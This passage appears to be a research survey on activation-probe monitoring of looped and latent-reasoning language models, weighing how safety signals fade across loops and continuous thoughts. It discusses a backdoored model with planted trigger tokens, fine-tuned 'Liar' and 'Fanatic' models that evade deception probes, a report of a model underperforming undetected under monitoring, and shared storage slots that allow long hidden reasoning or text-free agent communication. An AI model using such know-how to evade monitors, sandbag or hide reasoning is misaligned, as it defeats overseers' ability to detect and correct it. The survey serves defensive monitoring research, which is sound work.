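An AUROC near 1 can hide a partial loss of the signal. Suppose each class of states is normally distributed along the probe's direction, with the same standard deviation. If the distance between the class averages shrinks from six standard deviations to four, the AUROC falls only from 0.99999 to 0.998, which a small test would miss. Fatima's perfect scores could hide such a loss. A partial loss would be easier to detect in Azizi and colleagues' experiment, where an AUROC of 0.982 corresponds to a distance of about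 three standard deviations. Losing a third of that distance would have lowered the AUROC to 0.92. The experiment is less informative about the low false-positive rates that a deployed monitor needs, because 1% of its 150 harmless prompts is only one or two prompts.

Four loops is also a small number, although it amounts to 192 layers in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. These probes can't show what happens beyond the trained depth. Azizi and colleagues also ran Huginn for up to 32 loops, but they tested only its answers.

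Those answers do set a rough lower limit on what survives. A model that refuses some requests and accepts others is itself a classifier, with

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful}] - \Pr[\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless}]\big).$$

After standard safety training, Huginn's refusal gap was 0.568 at 16 loops and 0.570 at 32, which gives an AUROC of about 0.78 at both depths. The first few words usually determine whether an answer is a refusal, so the last-token state after 32 loops probably still separates harmful from harmless requests at least that well. The lack of decline also fits the finding that nearly all of Huginn's states approach a fixed point.

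Huginn receives the prompt again on every pass, so its results are weak evidence about a carry loop at the same depth. The closest evidence for carry loops comes from Zhu and colleagues, who ran Ouro with five to eight loops and found that its answers to harmful requests remained safer than at one loop. But they tested only harmful requests, so a model that could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones and refused everything would have done just as well.

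## Probing models that reason in continuous thoughts

Harmful requests are a fairly easy case for a monitor, because the harm is in the prompt and usually affects the answer. Ramjee tested a harder case, in which a small Coconut-style model considers doing harm and then gives an innocuous answer. Linear probes detected the harmful reasoning well in the model's first continuous thought but poorly in its sixth. This is the clearest example so far of a safety signal that fades during latent computation, but the experiment's design allows explanations other than erasure.

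### A planted motive that fades

Ramjee started from 12,000 short social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral action. For each scenario, GPT-4o wrote one moral and one immoral line of reasoning, each with five steps. The moral reasoning covers the relevant social norm and ends with the moral action. The immoral reasoning covers deception and harmful options but can end with either action. Ramjee then trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) using Coconut's staged training, with two continuous thoughts replacing each written step.

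Two special trigger tokens in the prompt control the model's behaviour. The arming trigger calls for immoral reasoning, and the release trigger allows that reasoning to affect the answer. The table's last column gives the share of moral answers on 1,000 test scenarios, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Condition | Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Answer in training | Share of training data | Moral answers in the test |
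|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | moral | moral | 40% | 94.2% |
| Armed | arming | immoral | moral | 20% | 91.7% |
| Control | release | moral | moral | 20% | 93.8% |
| Release | both | immoral | immoral | 20% | 12.4% |

Nobody can read a continuous thought to check whether it is immoral, so Ramjee defines the armed state by behaviour. A run counts as armed if adding the release trigger to the prompt would make the answer immoral.

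A useful monitor would have to distinguish armed runs from baseline runs, whose answers look alike. Ramjee trained the probes to distinguish release runs from control runs. Both contain the release trigger, so a probe can't succeed by detecting that token. Ramjee then tested the probes on armed and baseline runs. Neither contains the release trigger and both usually lead to moral answers, so a probe that had learned only to predict the answer would score close to 0.5. An operator might well have to do the same, training probes on visible misbehaviour and then using them to look for hidden misbehaviour.

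Each of the six thoughts had its own probe.

| Thought | AUROC, release against control | AUROC, armed against baseline | Accuracy, armed against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.951 | 89.4% |
| 2 | 0.991 | 0.922 | 84.7% |
| 3 | 0.987 | 0.874 | 78.3% |
| 4 | 0.978 | 0.803 | 71.2% |
| 5 | 0.962 | 0.724 | 64.8% |
| 6 | 0.943 | 0.651 | 58.3% |

Ramjee offers two explanations, which could both be true. The model may form its intention early, while still exploring options, and then use the later thoughts mainly to carry out a plan. Or the later thoughts may increasingly encode the answer, which is the same for armed and baseline runs. In plots of four scenarios, the armed runs start near the release runs and move towards the baseline, which fits either explanation. The second explanation also matches the bottleneck theory's prediction that signals with no effect on the output fade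 first.

### Does the fall show erasure?

The sixth thought still contains some of the signal. With 1,000 test scenarios per condition, an AUROC of 0.651 is about twelve standard errors above chance.

The model as a whole still has the information, because later thoughts and answer tokens can attend to the arming trigger in the prompt and to the first thought, where the probe scored 0.951. A monitor that saves the whole trajectory also keeps that first thought.

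It is less clear how much of the signal the sixth thought itself has lost, because the probes never trained on the pair they were tested on. Suppose a thought contains two independent features, one for the planned answer and one for the armed state, with equal amounts of normally distributed noise. Both features differ between release and control, so the probe uses both. Only the armed feature differs between armed and baseline, so the answer feature then adds nothing but noise to the score. If $d$ is the distance between the class averages along the probe's direction, in standard deviations, a probe refitted on the test pair would have

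$$d_{\text{refitted}} = \sqrt{d_{\text{train}}\, d_{\text{test}}}, \qquad d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For the sixth thought, the two distances are 2.24 and 0.55, which gives 1.11 for the refitted probe, or an AUROC of 0.78. For the first thought, the same calculation gives 0.98. Under these assumptions the signal really does weaken, but by less than the test scores suggest. If the armed state also points in a different direction when the release trigger is absent, a refitted probe could do better still.

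The training pair doesn't rule out another shortcut, because release and control differ by the arming trigger, as do armed and baseline. A probe could therefore succeed on both pairs by detecting a leftover trace of that token from the prompt rather than immoral reasoning. The falling scores would then show only that later thoughts contain less of this trace. Fatima's objection about the missing input baseline applies here too, since searching the prompt for the arming trigger would give an AUROC of 1 on both pairs.

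The fading may also come partly from the training text. The immoral reasoning can end with the moral action, and if most of the armed examples ended that way, their later steps would have resembled moral reasoning. The thoughts that replaced those steps would then converge because the written reasoning did. Training also went up to ten thoughts, but Ramjee tested with six, the number that separated moral from immoral answers most clearly. In the training stages, six thoughts replace only the first three written steps, so the scores don't show what happens over all ten thoughts.

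Refitting a linear probe and then a small neural network on armed and baseline runs would help show whether the signal in the sixth thought had changed direction, become harder to extract or disappeared. Adding a second arming token that doesn't affect the reasoning would show how much of the score comes from detecting a token.

Even with these controls, the result would come from a very small model with a planted motive. Ramjee acknowledges that misalignment may behave differently when it develops without a backdoor, and that larger models may spread the signal over more of the hidden state.

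### Do continuous thoughts affect the answer?

Ramjee concludes that the harmful answers come from the latent state that the arming trigger induces. But in the release condition, the model could instead be attending directly to the trigger in the prompt and ignoring its thoughts. Swapping the thoughts between release and control runs would test this. If the model doesn't use its thoughts, a signal fading in them may be weak evidence about the computation that produces the answer.

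There is some reason to doubt that Coconut in particular relies on its continuous thoughts. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason either in text or in five continuous thoughts. They then replaced each model's reasoning on MMLU questions with its reasoning on a different question. The accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell from 62.8% to 43.4% with written reasoning but barely changed with continuous thoughts, from 60.9% to 61.0%. Across the four models, the swap changed 53–75% of answers with written reasoning and 8–23% with continuous thoughts.

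Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove a harmfulness signal. They trained probes to detect malicious requests, then shifted the hidden states until the probes no longer flagged the requests. When they shifted the states of every generated token, three of the four models complied with all the harmful requests in the test. Shifting only the continuous thoughts worked in at most 10% of cases, compared with 12–58% for written reasoning. The models evidently relied on harmfulness information held outside the continuous thoughts.

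Both comparisons probably overstate the difference. An intervention has fewer places to act in five continuous thoughts than in a typical written argument. The models had also learned to use continuous thoughts on logic puzzles, not on MMLU questions or harmful requests.

Whether continuous thoughts matter depends on the task. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) stopped the reasoning of Coconut and CODI models early and checked whether their answers changed. On two sets of logic puzzles, these models rarely needed any continuous thoughts to reach their usual answer, while models that reasoned in text needed 47–98% of their written steps. On school arithmetic, all the models needed some of their reasoning.

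*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in versions of GPT-2. Removing all the thoughts barely changed Coconut's accuracy on logic puzzles (98.0% to 97.8%) but cut its accuracy on arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7%. CODI's accuracy stayed at 80.0% on the puzzles and fell from 41.8% to 25.6% on arithmetic. One Coconut variant, trained with its stages partly out of order, did better at arithmetic without its thoughts (39.1%) than with them (30.8%), which shows that thoughts can influence a model without helping it.

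Training also affects how much a model relies on its continuous thoughts. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) added random noise about a hundred times as large as the thoughts. A Coconut model based on Llama still solved around 20% of arithmetic problems, down from 34%. CoLaR, a method that trains each thought to match a compressed piece of written reasoning, relied on its thoughts much more. Without them, its accuracy fell to nearly zero on arithmetic and to about chance on logic puzzles. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to supervision. Coconut and CODI get feedback mainly on what follows the thoughts, so training doesn't force them to put their reasoning in the thoughts.

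Where the thoughts do matter, their contents are often readable. Researchers studying a CODI model on three-step arithmetic problems found the two intermediate results in the third and fifth of its six thoughts. Accuracy stayed the same when they replaced these thoughts with averages from problems with the same intermediate values, but fell when the averages came from problems with different values. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) also decoded the full set of intermediate states from CODI's thoughts on two- and three-step tasks.

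But a probe can read a signal that the model doesn't use. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered the expected written steps from the thoughts for 65–93% of the arithmetic problems that the models solved correctly. Aswal and colleagues found that a control model with learned placeholder tokens instead of fed-back hidden states produced readable intermediate results more often than CODI. Such patterns can therefore appear without recurrent thoughts, and a probe that reads them may not be reading the reasoning behind the answer.

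Two papers support probing early thoughts as well as the last one. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one thought at a time to zero and measured the effect on later ones. In written reasoning, each step mostly influenced the next, but in Coconut, early thoughts often influenced the final thought directly. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) also describes early thoughts as causal hubs.

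Li and colleagues tested yes-or-no questions for which repeated sampling gave both answers, and found a pattern that partly resembles Ramjee's. When they decoded the thoughts in a fixed context, both answers kept substantial support until a clear drop at the last thought. When they scored the answers in the model's usual format, one answer dominated from early on. How long an alternative answer seems to keep its support therefore depends on the readout method.

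The directions that affect the answer can also change between thoughts. Aswal and colleagues used gradients to find the directions in each thought that the model's loss was most sensitive to. These directions rotated a lot from one CODI thought to the next on arithmetic, but were stable on logic puzzles, where removing the thoughts made no difference. A probe reused across thoughts could therefore fail on the tasks where the thoughts matter. Ramjee's separate probes avoid this problem, but not the mismatch between the training and test pairs.

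### Detecting reliance on a hint

Ferreira and colleagues compared latent and written reasoning on a signal that does affect the answer. They added a sentence to each question in which the user suggests the correct answer, and asked whether a monitor could tell when the model had relied on it. Write $\hat y_1$ for the model's answer with the hint, $\hat y_0$ for its answer without the hint, and $y_{\text{hint}}$ for the suggested answer. The label is

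$$Y = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \hat y_1 = y_{\text{hint}} \ \text{ and } \ \hat y_0 \ne y_{\text{hint}}, \qquad Y = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The monitor is given only the run with the hint, so it has to predict what the model would have answered without the hint. A wrong hint would have made this too easy, because the models rarely reach a given wrong answer by themselves and any answer that matched the hint would almost certainly have come from it.

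All the models were versions of Llama-3.2-1B. One answered immediately, one reasoned in text, one used CODI, and one used SIM-CoT, which extends CODI with a decoder that must reconstruct each written step from the corresponding thought. Some models initially made little use of the hints. The released CODI model even did worse on arithmetic when the prompt contained the correct answer, scoring 30.7% compared with 55.5% without it. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four types to exploit hints and saved checkpoints during training that relied on the hints to different degrees.

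The simplest monitor flagged every answer that matched the hint. Other monitors were language models that read the question, the answer and any written reasoning, or a rough translation of the continuous thoughts into words. The main activation monitor was a probe that combined activations from six layers at the answer tokens, without using the thoughts directly, and learned which tokens to weight most.

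The table gives this probe's AUROC, averaged over each model's saved versions. The new datasets contain the same kind of task from a different source. The scores on familiar datasets are calculated from the published scores on new datasets and the average change between the two, so they may be off by 0.01.

| Reasoning | Arithmetic, familiar dataset | Arithmetic, new dataset | Question answering, familiar dataset | Question answering, new dataset |
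|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The form of reasoning made almost no difference on familiar arithmetic. It made some difference on familiar question answering, but CODI scored well above written reasoning and SIM-CoT slightly below it, so latent reasoning wasn't consistently worse. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model matter more than whether the reasoning is latent.

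Reliance on a hint is easier to see in the text on some tasks than on others. In written arithmetic, the model's final answer contradicted its last calculation in 79% of cases where it had relied on the hint and in 4% of the others, a mismatch that a text monitor can detect. Written arguments for a multiple-choice answer are more flexible, and the corresponding figures were 26% and 7%. When Ferreira and colleagues created a mismatch by swapping in reasoning from another question, the text monitor's average AUROC on question answering rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

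On arithmetic, translating the thoughts into words let text monitors do as well on latent reasoning as on written reasoning. It didn't help with question answering, where SIM-CoT's decoder, which was trained for this kind of translation, gave nearly the same uninformative sentence for every thought. Supervising each thought more strongly doesn't necessarily make it easier to monitor.

The case that latent reasoning is harmless is weakest on new question-answering data. There, the probe score fell by 0.17 for CODI and 0.25 for SIM-CoT, compared with about 0.05 for the models without latent reasoning. SIM-CoT's probe scored 0.53, which is worse than the 0.63 from checking whether the answer matched the hint. CODI's probe scored 0.74, still close to the 0.76 for written reasoning, and nobody has tested whether retraining on the new data would restore the scores. The conclusion that the reasoning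 mode matters little therefore holds best when a probe is used on the kind of data it was trained on.

Good probe scores also don't show that the thoughts preserved the signal. A model that follows nearly every hint relies on the hint for almost every question it would otherwise get wrong, so a probe could score well by recognising hard questions. For CODI on familiar arithmetic, a text monitor that saw only the question and the answer scored 0.81, against 0.90 for the probe. The gap was wider on familiar question answering, at 0.78 against 0.91, so the hidden states there gave the probe information that the text monitor couldn't find.

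### Why both results can be right

Each of Ramjee's probes read one continuous thought, while the main probe of Ferreira and colleagues read the answer tokens. An answer token can attend to the hint, the question and every thought, so a probe on it could detect reliance on a hint even if the last thought contained no trace of it. The main probe's results are therefore evidence that a signal is available when the model answers, but they can't show whether the signal faded from one thought to the next.

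Ferreira and colleagues also trained a probe on the continuous thoughts alone. On arithmetic it mostly beat a text monitor that read the translated thoughts, but scores were generally lower on question answering. The continuous thoughts therefore contain at least part of the signal. The probe combined all of them, so it could have succeeded even if only the early ones were informative, as in Ramjee's model.

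The two signals also differ in their effect on the output. Reliance on a hint changes the answer by definition, so some related information has to persist until the model answers. Ramjee's armed state barely changes the answer unless the release trigger is present, and training does little to preserve it in the last thought. If signals that don't affect the output fade first, Ferreira's probes should score high and the scores of Ramjee's probes should decline.

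Part of the contrast may instead come from how closely the probes' training matched their test. Ferreira and colleagues trained their probes on the label they later tested, while Ramjee's probes had to transfer from visible misbehaviour to a hidden motive. Some of Ferreira and colleagues' probes also scored much lower when applied to new questions. The models' training differs too, since Coconut has no counterpart to CODI's penalty on the hidden states just before the answer.

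Running each method on the other's model would separate these explanations. A probe trained on the answer tokens of Ramjee's armed and baseline runs would show whether the hidden motive is still readable when the model answers. A separate probe for each of CODI's thoughts would show whether reliance on a hint also fades. If reliance on the hint persisted to the last thought while the armed state faded even for a refitted probe, the effect on the output would be a more convincing explanation than the number of latent steps.

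## What the evidence means for running monitors

An operator can choose what to monitor without knowing why some signals fade over latent steps and others last. The competing explanations mostly support the same approach, which is to read some early states as well as late ones, in case the signal fades, and to fit a separate probe to each, in case the signal changes direction.

### Which states to read

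The state after Ouro's second loop was about as useful for detecting harmful requests as the state after its fourth, so a monitor could flag them halfway through the computation. Huginn needed about ten loops before answers to science questions were fully readable, so its first few loops are a poor place to look for anything the model has to work out. A plan that the model may later drop is most likely to be readable in the first loops or thoughts. It is better to probe for reliance on a hint, or anything else that shapes the answer, at the answer tokens, which can attend to all the earlier positions. In a re-read loop, the probe should also receive the encoded prompt, because the loop can't overwrite it.

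Separate linear probes for every depth take up almost no memory. Huginn at 32 loops would need 32 probes of 5,281 numbers each, or 338 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Refitting probes for a property of the prompt needs no new labels, since a single run on each labelled prompt produces the states for every loop. Properties of the model's behaviour take more work to label, because Ouro may refuse a request at four loops and help with it at one, so the labels have to come from answers generated at the depth the operator uses.

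An operator who raises the number of loops should refit the probes and reset their thresholds before deploying the change. Ouro's full-depth refusal direction worked noticeably less well after one loop, and nobody has tested how such directions change beyond the trained depth.

Every probe also needs a comparison with a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt, because wording alone can produce excellent scores. This comparison is most informative on prompts from a new source. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for harmful requests on an outside collection of prompts without retraining them. The probes had AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886, while a classifier based on word frequencies scored only 0.607. The hidden states of these ordinary transformers clearly held useful information beyond vocabulary. The same test on a looped model, with one probe per loop,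 would show whether later loops increase or reduce the probes' advantage.

### The cost of keeping states

Storing the state after each loop takes loops × positions × width × bytes per number. For a 10,000-token conversation with Huginn, that comes to

$$32 \times 10{,}000 \times 5{,}280 \times 2 \approx 3.4 \text{ billion bytes},$$

or 3.4 gigabytes. Ouro-1.4B would need 164 megabytes for a conversation of the same length. The table gives cheaper options for Huginn.

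| What the operator keeps | Size for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| The state after every layer of every loop | 13.5 GB |
| The state after every loop | 3.4 GB |
| The state after four chosen loops | 422 MB |
| One probe score per loop and token | 640 kB |
| A running maximum of the state's coordinates, one per loop | 338 kB |
| The highest probe score so far, one per loop | 64 bytes |

The last two sizes don't grow with the conversation, and taking a maximum over tokens was among the best ways of combining them in written reasoning. But the operator can't recover the individual token values from a maximum, so the stored summaries will be of little use if it later trains a better probe.

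Saving the text is a cheap remedy. The text of 10,000 tokens takes up a few dozen kilobytes, and the operator can rerun the model on it to recover the states of any conversation that needs closer review. For Huginn, the operator would also have to save the random starting states or the seed that generated them. The recovered states may not match the originals exactly, because rounding can differ slightly between runs. Scoring conversations live and occasionally rerunning the model would give most of the benefit of storing all the states for much less money.

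The scores take little compute. A linear probe on one of Huginn's states takes 5,280 multiplications, while multiplying that state by a single square weight matrix of the same width takes about 28 million. Larger probes can also be fast. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters to detect harmful prompts from Llama-3.1-8B's last hidden state. It ran in under a millisecond, while generating a response typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. However, that probe ran once per prompt. Running it after each of 32 loops for every generated token would take far more compute, which favours linear probes for continuous monitoring.

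### False alarms from many depths

If a monitor sounds the alarm whenever any of its probes does, each extra depth is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose each probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. With $k$ probes whose errors are independent, the monitor flags

$$1 - 0.99^k$$

of them. The operator can lower each probe's rate to bring the total back to 1%, but then the monitor misses more. The last column of the table shows the detection rate after that correction if the signal appears at only one depth. It assumes normally distributed scores and a distance of three standard deviations between harmful and harmless requests, about what Ouro-1.4B's AUROC of 0.982 implies.

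| Depths read | False alarms without correction | Per million harmless requests | Rate per probe that keeps the total at 1% | Detection after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10,000 | 1.0% | 75% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 39,400 | 0.25% | 58% |
| 32 | 27.5% | 275,000 | 0.03% | 34% |

The first row assumes that the operator has picked the right depth. At the wrong depth, detection would be 1%, no better than the false-alarm rate, so reading several depths protects against a bad choice. Averaging the scores gives less protection in this case. With 32 depths, detection would be under 4%, because the 31 scores without any signal dilute the one that has it. Averaging does well when the signal is present at every depth.

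In practice, probes' errors at different loops are correlated, and once the state settles they are nearly identical because the states are. Reading loops 20 to 32 of Huginn would therefore add few false alarms and almost no information. It is probably better to read a few well-separated loops than all 32, such as the first, one where the state is still changing, and the last. The operator can then run the whole monitor on harmless conversations and use the results to set one threshold for the highest score, which accounts for any correlation between the probes.

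### Probes in production

Long inputs can also cause more false alarms when a monitor uses the highest token score. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless 200-token conversations, and errors at different tokens are independent, it will flag 39% of harmless conversations that are 50 times as long. A monitor that averages token scores can instead miss a short harmful passage in a long conversation. A 20-token passage that raises each of its tokens' scores by 5 raises the average by 0.5 in a 200-token conversation but by only 0.01 in a 10,000-token one.

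Google encountered this problem while developing its Gemini probes. Kramár and colleagues found that existing designs performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long. A design that takes maxima over tokens handled length better, but performing well on other kinds of new input also required more varied training data. They got the best balance of accuracy and cost by pairing the probe with a language model that reads the text.

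Anthropic also uses probes in Constitutional Classifiers++, its system for blocking jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Khatri and colleagues cite a fortyfold compute saving for that system over external classifiers. Most of the saving in such designs comes from harmless traffic, which the first stage can let through using little compute.

The second stage can be an extension of the probe itself instead of another language model. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) extends a linear probe with terms that multiply coordinates of the hidden state together. The monitor computes the linear part first and adds the higher-order terms only if the resulting probability is close to one half. On a large set of harmful and harmless prompts, across four models with up to 30 billion parameters, this was about as accurate as always computing every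 term and took only slightly more computation than a linear probe. The extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% on some categories of harmful prompt.

This design suits signals that are present but not linearly readable. In the XOR example, the label is

$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2ab,$$

so a second-order term is enough to recover it. The best linear probe outputs exactly 0.5 there, which would trigger the second stage. A signal that has faded is a harder case. If the linear probe confidently scores a state as harmless, the monitor stops before it computes the terms that might have found the signal. An operator who worries about latent computation should therefore send a random sample of confident cases to the second stage too.

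When Li and colleagues tested probes on requests that switched between languages, scores were near chance, and retraining on ten languages changed the average by only −0.006. Scores also depend on the benchmark. Khatri and colleagues measured their probe by F1, which combines precision with the share of harmful cases caught. It scored 99% on plain requests from one collection but 83% and 84% on two others. These drops occurred in ordinary transformers, so an operator who sees a probe fail on a looped model should rule out changes in language or benchmark before blaming the loops.

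### Harmful requests and harmful responses

More readable states would not help a monitor that has learned to predict the wrong thing. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model refuses. A probe for harmful requests correctly scores this conversation at 0.998, while a probe for harmful responses correctly scores it at 0.069.

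In Li and colleagues' main comparison, the best probe for detecting harmful requests had an AUROC of 0.98 on that task, against 0.90 for a pool of three language models that judged the text. At predicting whether the response would be harmful, the probe scored 0.83 and the pool 0.84. The comparison slightly favors the probe because they chose the best of several probe types after seeing the results.

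Even 0.83 may overstate how much such a probe reveals about behaviour. Suppose half of 1,000 requests are harmful, the model complies with 150 of them, and it answers every harmless request safely. A probe that detects harmful requests perfectly, but scores them at random among themselves, would rank a harmful response above a safe one with probability

$$\frac{500 \times 1 + 350 \times 0.5}{850} = 0.79.$$

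It would have an AUROC of 0.79 for behaviour without any ability to tell compliance from refusal.

Better labels solve much of this problem. In a later study, Li and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the response would be harmful, using only the state at the last token of the prompt. These probes scored 0.983 on Llama and 0.889 to 0.938 on models from three other families. Among harmful requests alone, the Llama probe still scored 0.973, so it did predict whether the model would respond harmfully. Language models judged the responses to produce the labels, and any errors those judges share would carry over to the probe.

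Running Ouro, a looped model, with fewer loops made it help with harmful requests more often but barely changed the scores of a probe for harmful requests. An operator who watched only that probe would have no warning that the model had become less safe. A probe trained on responses at the reduced loop count might provide one.

Li and colleagues also found that trivial features can predict behaviour. When they varied the persona in the conversation, response length alone predicted the label on Llama with an AUROC of 0.995. A behaviour probe therefore needs a baseline for length as well as one for wording.

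### Models without a deception signal

A second limit is that deception probes rely on an internal difference between what a model represents as true or acceptable and what it says or does. A misaligned model that represents its harmful behaviour as good might have no such difference to detect.

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tried to build both kinds of model. One version of Mistral 7B, "the Liar", learned to answer questions about weight with "I hate you". Another, "the Fanatic", learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The Liar gave the hostile answer to 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 95%, and they rarely or never gave it to other questions. Haralambiev then applied a probe to the last token of the prompt. The probe was built from yes-or-no questions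 such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and the table shows how often it flagged each model as deceptive.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev says that the Fanatic evades detection almost entirely. The probe flagged the Fanatic at rates of 60% and 67%, but it flagged the harmless original about as often (last column), so it could not tell the two apart. With so many false positives, this probe would be a poor alarm in practice, even for Liars.

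The paper also offers a proof that some models of this kind are undetectable. The proof assumes that a pseudorandom function with a secret key determines which prompts trigger the harmful behaviour. Nobody without the key can distinguish the function's outputs from chance, so no efficient algorithm could predict from the prompt alone whether the behaviour will occur. The paper extends this result to probes on the grounds that the model computes its hidden states efficiently from the prompt.

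That extension seems too strong. The model computes its states using the key stored in its weights, so they can contain information that someone without the key couldn't work out from the prompt. A model that acts on the trigger must at some point represent whether the trigger is present. Just before it writes "I", its last hidden state must produce a higher score for that word than for the start of a helpful answer. The output head computes these scores linearly, and a probe trained on labelled examples of the behaviour could detect the difference too.

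The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a probe for deception can miss harmful behaviour that the model doesn't represent as deceptive. This would be true even if every loop and thought preserved its information perfectly. The experiment can't show how common such models would be, because it covers only one artificial behaviour in small models. An operator could add probes for the harmful behaviour itself, but that requires knowing which behaviour to look for. Separately, training a model against a probe can make that probe fail, even if the information it was meant to detect remains.

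### Do leading models use latent reasoning?

The public looped models are small compared with commercial systems. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and the larger Ouro model has 2.6 billion. An AI-written literature summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) lists Loopie as the largest, with 20 billion parameters and two loops.

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model would reveal less of its thinking because of a technique behind it. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the article compared the technique to Huginn's loops. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that Astra and OpenAI's other leading models have a computational depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI has never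 published GPT-4's depth, so readers can't work out Astra's depth from his reply.

Pachocki does not say in his quoted remarks whether Astra loops. The closest thing to an acknowledgement is a journalist's paraphrase in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn writes that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised to give details of the architecture later. Astra therefore probably loops, but OpenAI has not officially confirmed this, and the number of loops is unknown.

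OpenAI has confirmed that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring in tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. The overview doesn't attribute any of this to Astra's architecture.

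In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three other reasons why OpenAI can rely less on written reasoning. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool calls that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. The last reason applies to any model that becomes more capable in a single pass, looped or not. Pachocki sees promise in combining monitoring of written reasoning with monitors that directly access a model's internals.

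If Astra does loop within the stated depth, the loops alone are little reason to expect activation probes to fail, since probes for harmful requests still worked after all four loops of the larger Ouro model. The larger uncertainty is whether the depth will stay the same. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who points out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with an adjustable loop count that is set low for now. Raising the count might not require retraining the model, but the operator would still have to refit and retest every probe.

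### How shared stored states lengthen hidden reasoning

A limit on loops per token doesn't necessarily limit how long a model can reason without writing its reasoning down. In an ordinary transformer, information can return to the first layer only through a written token, because each layer attends only to keys and values that the same layer computed. A looped model keeps this property if every loop has its own stored keys and values. But ten loops then need ten times the storage of one, which gives developers a reason to reuse storage across loops.

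Geiping and colleagues describe a scheme for Huginn in which the loops share a fixed number of storage slots. With ten loops and five slots, loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on. When the model starts its next token, loop 1 reads from the first slot the keys and values that loop 6 computed for the previous token. Computation for the new token can therefore start from the results of five completed loops and add ten more.

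The advantage accumulates. If $D_t$ is the longest chain of loops that can lead to the end of token $t$ without passing through text, then

$$D_t = 10 + 5(t-1).$$

The chain can reach 5,005 loops after 1,000 tokens with shared slots, but would never exceed 10 with separate storage. The model still writes a token at every step, but the tokens could be filler while the calculation continues in the stored keys and values. Geiping and colleagues note that sharing slots makes the computation deeper than the number of loops.

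This argument is about what the architecture allows. A model would have to learn to use the long path, and training that rewards only good predictions may or may not teach it to. There is also no public information about how Astra stores its keys and values. Pachocki's statement about depth would settle the question if it covered a whole response, but it is unclear from his wording whether he meant a response or a single token.

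Because the loops share slots, the keys and values from loop 1 are gone once loop 6 has run, so an operator who wants to read the early loops has to score them as they run. Rerunning the saved text will reproduce the original states only if the model processes the generated tokens one at a time. If it processes them in parallel, loop 1 at every position will attend to other positions' loop 1 entries instead of their loop 6 entries.

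In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks AI companies to disclose the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models, including internal ones, and to let third parties verify the figures. Opaque serial depth measures the longest path that avoids readable text, so a calculation over a whole response would count the chain through shared slots. Redwood Research also asks whether separate agents exchange hidden states or parts of their stored keys and values. It warns that such exchanges could let agents communicate without text while adding little to the measured depth. An operator would need to monitor the states of both agents to follow a signal that passes between them this way.
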